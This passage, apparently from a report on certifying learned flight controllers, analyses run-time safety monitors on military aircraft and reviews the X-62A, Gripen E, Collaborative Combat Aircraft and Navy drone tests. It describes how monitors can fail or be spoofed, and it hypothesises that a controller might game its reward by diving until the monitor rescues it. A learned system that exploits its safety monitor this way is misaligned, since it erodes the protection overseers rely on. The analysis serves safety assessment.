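Multiplying the two numbers assumes that whatever puts the aircraft in danger doesn't also prevent the recovery. A fault in a sensor shared by the controller and the monitor can do both. If a faulty navigation unit gives an altitude 300 metres too high, the controller may descend too far while the monitor calculates that there is plenty of room. If this happens once per 100,000 hours, it adds ten losses per million hours to the one already expected, and improving the recovery manoeuvre wouldn't prevent any of them.

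A separate radar altimeter and the input manager's consistency checks would help, but sensors can also deteriorate gradually without giving an impossible reading. Costello (2020), in *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, used simulations to find a measurable point at which degraded sensors no longer support sound decisions. A monitor could use a similar threshold to end a mission while the sensors are still good enough for the aircraft to return.

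The recovery may also be weaker than the monitor's model predicts. If battle damage halves the available acceleration to 20 m/s², the aircraft in the dive needs 300 metres to recover instead of 175. A monitor still set for 40 m/s² will intervene at 212 metres, which is too late even if the recovery is flown correctly. Engineers can design for the worst damage they expect, but then an undamaged aircraft has to stay higher than it needs to.

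An enemy can make both numbers worse. False navigation signals could keep the monitor from detecting a hill. They could also make it detect a hill that isn't there, so that an aircraft hiding in a valley climbs into view of a missile battery. An opponent who knows that the aircraft always rolls level and pulls up at 5 g can predict its path for the next few seconds. In a dogfight close to the ground, a good opponent might force a rescue every hour instead of every 100 hours. Even if the rescue worked as well as before, the loss rate would rise to one per 10,000 hours.

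The least understood problem is a controller that learns to rely on the monitor. If designers train it in a simulator with the monitor switched on and do not penalize rescues, diving until the monitor pulls the aircraft up may be a good way to earn reward. At the same rate of failed rescues, a controller that did this ten times an hour would lose one aircraft per 1,000 hours. Each rescue would also begin at the last moment when recovery is possible, so a small error in the terrain map could make any of them fail.

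This is a prediction based on how reinforcement learning works, and direct evidence from aircraft is hard to find. Hobbs and colleagues say it is still an open question how best to include such monitors in training. Training without the monitor avoids the dependence, but the controller may then respond badly to interventions because it never encountered one in training. Penalizing each intervention should help, though the penalty has to be large enough to change the controller's behavior without making it too cautious to complete its task.

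Testers can deal with part of the problem by limiting rescues as well as crashes. On an aircraft such as the X-62A, a modified F-16 that has flown learned controllers, they could record every intervention and the altitude remaining. A controller that needed ten rescues an hour would then fail its test even if every rescue succeeded. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the controller itself.

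### When monitors disagree

An aircraft usually needs several monitors. One design described by Hobbs and colleagues has them at four layers, checking stability, guidance commands, waypoints and the assignment of tasks. Other monitors are meant to prevent collisions with the ground or other aircraft and entry into forbidden airspace, and their recovery maneuvers can conflict. If an aircraft can avoid a hill only by crossing a border, the system has to decide which limit to violate.

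One experimental system handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if the aircraft then breaks a less urgent limit. This keeps each monitor simple and easy to replace, but makes the program that chooses between them harder to verify. A combined system can instead look for a manoeuvre that satisfies every limit. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes one that joins Auto GCAS with a system for avoiding other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that such integration costs more and takes longer.

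The same difficulty appears in groups of vehicles. At the Robotarium, outside researchers run their own code on a swarm of small wheeled robots. The laboratory uses control barrier functions to prevent collisions, so its staff don't have to verify each program. That is encouraging, but a wheeled robot can stop to avoid a collision, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving. Two aircraft that both pull up to avoid the same hill may collide above it, even though each recovery is safe by itself.

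### What no monitor covers

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) claims that a learned component may still contain surprises but that they will not affect safety. This can be true only of dangers for which someone has set a measurable limit and designed a recovery.

A run-time monitor can keep an aircraft above the ground, inside its airspace and away from its neighbours, but the aircraft can still lose every fight. The monitor can't distinguish a clever retreat from a pointless one. Costello's tests of an autonomous helicopter show a milder form of the problem. The helicopter could complete its landing task in controlled conditions, but not in unexpected ones that called for a pilot's judgement. A monitor might have prevented a crash, but it would not have enabled the helicopter to complete the task.

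A monitor can only partly prevent attacks on the wrong targets. It can enforce limits on time and area, but to stop the network from attacking a lorry by mistake, it would have to recognise lorries better than the network does, which would make it another complex classifier in need of approval. The aircraft can also abort before firing, but once an unguided bomb is released, the monitor has no safe command to switch to.

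Engineers cannot program a boundary for every harm. Suppose an uncrewed jet repeatedly flies towards a foreign warship and turns away 20 kilometres from it. The jet never enters forbidden airspace or points a weapon, but the ship's crew may reasonably conclude that an attack is coming and shoot first. Engineers could forbid flight within 50 kilometres of the ship, but the same manoeuvre might look threatening at 60 kilometres during a crisis and harmless at 10 during an exercise.

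## Where intelligent controllers are allowed to fly

Because monitors can't prevent every harm, the authorities that approve test flights also decide which airspace the aircraft uses, whether a pilot is aboard to take over, and who may fire weapons. Flights since 2022 show what limits they have set. Readers can learn little about the software from the word "AI" in accounts of these flights, because companies use the word both for networks trained in simulation and for software that may consist of hand-written rules.

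### The X-62A dogfights

The best-documented learned controllers in a fighter flew on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has turned into a testbed for autonomy software. After the AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved such controllers from simulated F-16s to the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded their software in early December 2022 and flew it several times within days. According to Breaking Defense, testers could change the algorithms, reload them and fly again within hours.

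*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or about 4,800 lines per flight. The flights therefore tested a series of different controllers, so the early flights are weak evidence about the last version.

Kohler attributes a historical ban on machine learning to high risk and a lack of independent control. The X-62A's safety pilots provided that control because they could disengage the software without relying on it. This was especially important because little had been proved about the networks. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Pentagon as saying that the team worked "in advance of formal verification methods". The team trained and tested the agents to stay within the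 flight envelope, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and obey combat training rules. It also tested whether the agents kept to weapons engagement zones and had a clear line of fire.

In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. They were 1.1 seconds from meeting if that was their closing speed.

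A safety pilot can do little in 1.1 seconds. The switch protected the crew from a controller that went wrong over several seconds, but in a head-on pass the crew's safety depended mostly on the controller keeping its distance. The gradual build-up helped because the gentler manoeuvres would probably have revealed a dangerous agent. Officials say the safety pilots never had to use the switch during the dogfights.

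The closest approach in the supervised flights was 2,000 feet, four times the usual 500-foot minimum in US Air Force training. The AlphaDogfight winner sometimes came within 100 feet in simulation, and The Washington Times (2024) notes that nobody had yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The contrast suggests that designers can teach a network to respect a separation limit, at least well enough for a few supervised flights.

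Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory said who won, so the public result is about safety. It rests on only 21 flights. Even if none of them had needed a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about 13% of flights, at 95% confidence.

Kohler also calls the programme the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. This is true only if "autonomy" means that the software chooses the manoeuvres, as it did on the X-62A. Neural networks were already correcting the control surfaces of NASA's F-15 in 2006, but a pilot chose the manoeuvres.

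Another X-62A campaign, HAVE HEAT, addressed a weakness of the AlphaDogfight result, which came from a simulator that gave each agent its opponent's exact position. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that in HAVE HEAT the software used a live infrared sensor to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. An infrared sensor detects another aircraft's heat and measures its direction well, but it doesn't measure distance directly, so the software has to estimate the distance and can be wrong. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing* reports that the Air Force is now upgrading the X-62A's mission systems so that it can test combat systems and cooperation with other aircraft.

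### The Gripen E

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German defence software company Helsing put a learned controller, Centaur, in a production fighter, the Gripen E. Helsing (2025) says that it trained Centaur by self-play reinforcement learning, and that Centaur acquires decades of virtual combat experience in as little as 24 hours. This experience is useful only to the extent that the simulator is accurate.

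The companies announced three flights between 28 May and 3 June. On the third flight, Centaur fought a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. It flew the manoeuvres and signalled to its own pilot when to fire. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) adds that the missiles were simulated and that an airborne radar aircraft sent target data to both sides.

Saab (2025) reports that the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and cut off the command-and-control data in some runs. Cutting off the data was a useful test because jamming could do the same in war. The companies did not publish how much worse Centaur performed without the data.

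Accounts of the flights disagree on whether Centaur controlled the aircraft or only advised the pilot. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* describes the first two flights as simulator runs and the third as a flight in which the pilot followed Centaur's commands. Helsing says that Centaur had "full machine control" once the pilot switched it on, and that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. The companies' account is probably right because it is first-hand and more detailed, though both companies have a product to sell.

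Saab stresses that the aircraft didn't have to stay on military test ranges, and Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* places the flights in Swedish civil airspace. The Gripen E had more freedom than the X-62A, but its task was also more forgiving. Two aircraft 40 kilometres apart and closing at 600 metres per second take more than a minute to meet, so a safety pilot has time to notice and correct a bad turn.

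Saab has since flown its own agent on the Gripen E in similar long-range scenarios. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* describes agents that improve their decisions using results from simulated flight hours, so this controller is also learned.

### Mission software sold separately

Unlike these two fighters, the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft have to fly without a pilot. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) is the standard interface between their mission software and their flight software. Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reports that the service validated A-GRA in February 2026 and published it in July. Software companies use a development kit to write mission software to the standard, and the aircraft makers connect it to their own flight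 software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

In outline, an order passes through the aircraft like this:

1. A person sends a mission-level order, such as "defend this area".
2. The mission software turns the order into a route, a speed or a position relative to another aircraft.
3. These commands cross the interface in a standard form.
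4. The flight software works out how to move the control surfaces. Ideally, it refuses any command that would break a flight limit.
5. The aircraft's position and condition go back across the interface, and the mission software plans its next command.

If engineers can show that the flight software keeps the aircraft safe for every sequence of commands the interface permits, the result holds whatever program issues the commands. The Air Force can then replace one company's mission software with another's without repeating the analysis. A run-time monitor makes a learned controller replaceable for the same reason.

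The argument fails if *C* contains commands that are safe for the aircraft but dangerous for its neighbours. For example, the mission software might send the jet to a point that a tanker already occupies. The speed, bank angle and load could all be within limits, so the flight software would reject the command only if it also had the tanker's position. Somebody therefore has to decide which side of the interface prevents collisions, and approve that side for the task.

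It also fails if the mission software can interfere directly with the flight software, for instance by using up processing time on a shared computer. In a sister standard for mission systems, the US Air Force promises "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical parts. Its slides for A-GRA contain no such promise.

Separation matters because the mission software may be updated very often. UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time* reports that Shield AI, which makes the mission software Hivemind, expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. No version would then fly long enough to build a useful safety record, so whatever keeps the aircraft from crashing must be outside that software.

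### Collaborative Combat Aircraft in flight

The programme has two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury. Their testing consists of the manufacturers' own tests, independent evaluation at Edwards Air Force Base and operational assessment at Nellis Air Force Base (Aerotech News, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*, 2025).

The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October. An Anduril executive said that no operator with a stick and throttle was flying the YFQ-44A behind the scenes (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). An operator did watch the flight "on the loop" (Taylor, 2025, *YFQ-44A collaborative combat aircraft begins flight testing*). Anduril calls this semi-autonomous.

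In February 2026, a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with Sidekick, mission software from Collins Aerospace. Someone switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console, and an operator then sent the aircraft mission-level commands, according to Taylor's *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*. Airforce Technology adds that Sidekick delivered "precise piloting commands", so mission software may steer the aircraft quite closely. It is unclear from either account whether Collins trained Sidekick or wrote its rules by hand.

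That month Hivemind also made its first flight on the YFQ-44A. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the test covered changes to the mission in flight and some initial behaviours. According to the US Air Force, both programs have now flown on both prototypes. Hivemind has also flown Northrop Grumman's Model 437, which carried out patrol and target-engagement manoeuvres and then switched back to Northrop's own software. These flights are good evidence that the interface works, but they don't show that the tactics are effective.

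During an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in July, airmen serviced YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert missiles and relaunched the aircraft. The Air Force's operational test centre observed and collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). Trevithick's *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (2026) reports that by September the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters but had not yet begun teaming trials.

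In October an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A from the air. Executive Gov reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions, which the jet's own software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. This is close to the intended use in war, except that a pilot may have to direct several jets at once while flying an aircraft and watching for enemies. A planned test with one jet doesn't show how many a pilot can manage.

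Several of the aircraft flew in formation under Hivemind on 26 October and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range. The flight became public in November, and *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes it as a first for the programme. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which type they were. The number affects the risk of collision because every pair of aircraft must stay apart, and two aircraft form one pair, four form six and eight form 28.

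Both prototypes have now fired a missile at a digital target. The Fury fired one in July after a human operator authorised the shot. A YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Such a shot shows that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and receives target data, but it does not test whether the software can tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner.

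### A crash in the flight software

The programme's one publicly reported crash was traced to the autopilot, not to tactics. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff and was destroyed, but nobody was injured. Ryan, in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, reports that General Atomics traced the cause to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* attributes the fault to a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. Flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

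An autopilot can use the weight to work out how much lift the aircraft needs, and the centre of gravity to work out how hard the tail must push to hold the nose steady. Suppose an aircraft weighs 40,000 newtons (about 4 tonnes) and its tail is 4 metres behind the wing. If the software's value for the centre of gravity is 10 centimetres too far forward, the tail pushes down 1,000 newtons too hard and the nose rises. Feedback would have time to correct this at altitude, but may not just after takeoff. The published accounts don't give the size of the real error.

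They also don't describe the autopilot as learned, and a miscalculated weight sounds more like a fault in conventional software. If so, a ban on learned controllers would not have saved the aircraft. The fault was in the layer that A-GRA leaves to the aircraft maker and that needs the most evidence, and engineers can make mistakes there even without a learned controller.

One crash isn't enough to calculate a loss rate, because the total flight hours aren't public. Official accounts of the programme's tests up to early December 2026 also give no failure rates or counts of human takeovers.

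### The US Navy's target drones

The US Navy has tested similar software on the BQM-177A, a jet drone normally used as a missile target. Southern Maryland News Net reports that the Navy and Shield AI first checked the drone's new control laws and basic behaviours in August 2025. On 11 December, Hivemind flew two of the drones over the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. They received commands from a virtual F/A-18 fighter and defended patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft.

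This is about as permissive as the safety rules get. The Navy uses these drones for target practice and expects to lose them, nobody is aboard, and the range is over the sea. The drones could collide with each other but not with their leader or their enemies, which existed only in software. Simulated enemies also make a test cheap to repeat, but they do only what their programmers thought of, so they reveal little about an opponent who adapts.

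A Navy admiral called Shield AI's Hivemind software "AI-enabled autonomy", a term that could apply to either trained or hand-written software. Shield AI took part in the X-62A programme, so it has worked with learned agents. Hivemind on a target drone could still be mostly hand-written rules, or a mixture of rules and learned components.

### What each aircraft was allowed to do

"Not stated" in the table means that the companies' and services' published accounts leave the point out.

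| Aircraft and test | Layer controlled | Known to be learned? | Person aboard | Airspace | Override | Weapons authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, 2022–23 | Flight path and tactics | Yes | Safety pilots | Around Edwards Air Force Base | Independent switch in the cockpit | Mock combat only |
| Gripen E with Centaur, 2025 | Flight path and tactics | Yes | Safety pilot | Baltic Sea, reportedly civil airspace | Pilot takes back control | Pilot fires; simulated missiles |
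| YFQ-42A with Sidekick, February 2026 | Mission | Not stated | No | Not stated | Ground operator sends commands; details not stated | No firing reported |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Mission | Not stated | No | Mojave Desert | Not stated | Human operator authorised the shot |
| YFQ-44A under F-22 control, October 2026 | Mission | Not stated | No | Not stated | F-22 pilot sends orders; details not stated | Simulated combat tasks |
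| Formation with Hivemind, October 2026 | Mission and team | Not stated | No | Not stated | Not stated | No firing reported |
| Two BQM-177As with Hivemind, December 2025 | Mission and team | Not stated | No | Sea range | Not stated | Simulated enemies |

In every case where the software is known to be learned, a pilot was aboard to take over. The uncrewed jets may well carry trained networks, but the public doesn't know whether they do, so their flights aren't evidence that authorities now trust such networks without a pilot.

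The weapons column is more uniform. A person made the decision to fire in every account that identifies who made it, which is a stricter practice than Directive 3000.09 requires.

### Do the restrictions give away an advantage?

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued against human control of this kind in combat in December 2023. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, as DefenseScoop reports. He thought people could watch the software but would lose if they tried to intervene. He estimated that the best pilot reacts in a few tenths of a second and the software in a microsecond.

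The microsecond figure is an exaggeration. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight agent issued 50 commands a second, one every 20,000 microseconds, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. Reacting faster is still an advantage in a close fight, because at the X-62A's 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft come about 500 feet closer in three-tenths of a second.

The time a human takes to approve a shot matters less at long range. Suppose two aircraft are 60 kilometres apart, flying towards each other at 300 metres per second each, and one fires a missile that averages 1,000 metres per second. The missile takes about 46 seconds to arrive, so a pilot who spends four seconds approving the shot uses less than a tenth of that time. The delay could still decide an even contest, and it grows with the number of aircraft. If four jets propose a shot at the same moment and one pilot approves them in turn,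 the last approval comes after 16 seconds, by which time the two sides are almost 10 kilometres closer.

Kendall's warning therefore applies best to close combat and to pilots who direct many jets. It applies less well to the F-22 test, in which the pilot gave general orders and the software flew the manoeuvres at its own speed.

Other restrictions limit combat performance in different ways. A ban on head-on gun attacks removes the tactic that won AlphaDogfight, though a commander could lift the ban in war if the designers had also trained the network to fight without the ban. Keeping conventional flight software beneath learned tactics barely reduces performance while the aircraft is undamaged, because the wings and engine limit how tightly it can turn. Slow approval of new tactics may be the most harmful restriction against an enemy who changes methods every month, and A-GRA is meant to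 remove it.

The manufacturers also think that software is overtaking pilots. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive who flew with Centaur, told TWZ that a pilot's victory over such an opponent is "not a given". He also said that the pilots who still have a chance will soon lose it. Helsing claimed only "human-level capabilities" for Centaur at that stage.

The opposing view is that these tests show very little about war and so don't justify loosening the rules. The learned agents fought one crewed aircraft at a time, in scenarios both sides had agreed beforehand, and the drones fought simulated enemies. None of the published accounts mentions decoys or deliberate jamming, though the Gripen runs without command data come closest to such conditions. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the school that flew the X-62A, told Kohler that dogfighting was only "the problem to solve" so that flight testing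 of such software could begin.

This view is right about the evidence, but the same lack of evidence weakens Kendall's case. Showing that restrictions surrender an advantage requires comparing how often the same software wins with and without them. The only public result is the 5–0 score in a simulator, where the software flew without restrictions. Kendall did say after a DARPA briefing that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether those wins came in flight or in simulation, and the structure of the test could explain many of them.

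A fair comparison would also need far more fights than anyone has flown. Suppose the restrictions reduce the software's win rate from 60% to 50%. Testers would need nearly 400 fights under each set of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. A simulator can run 800 fights quickly. The Air Force could fly 20 of them to check the simulator, but that would reveal only the simulator's larger errors.
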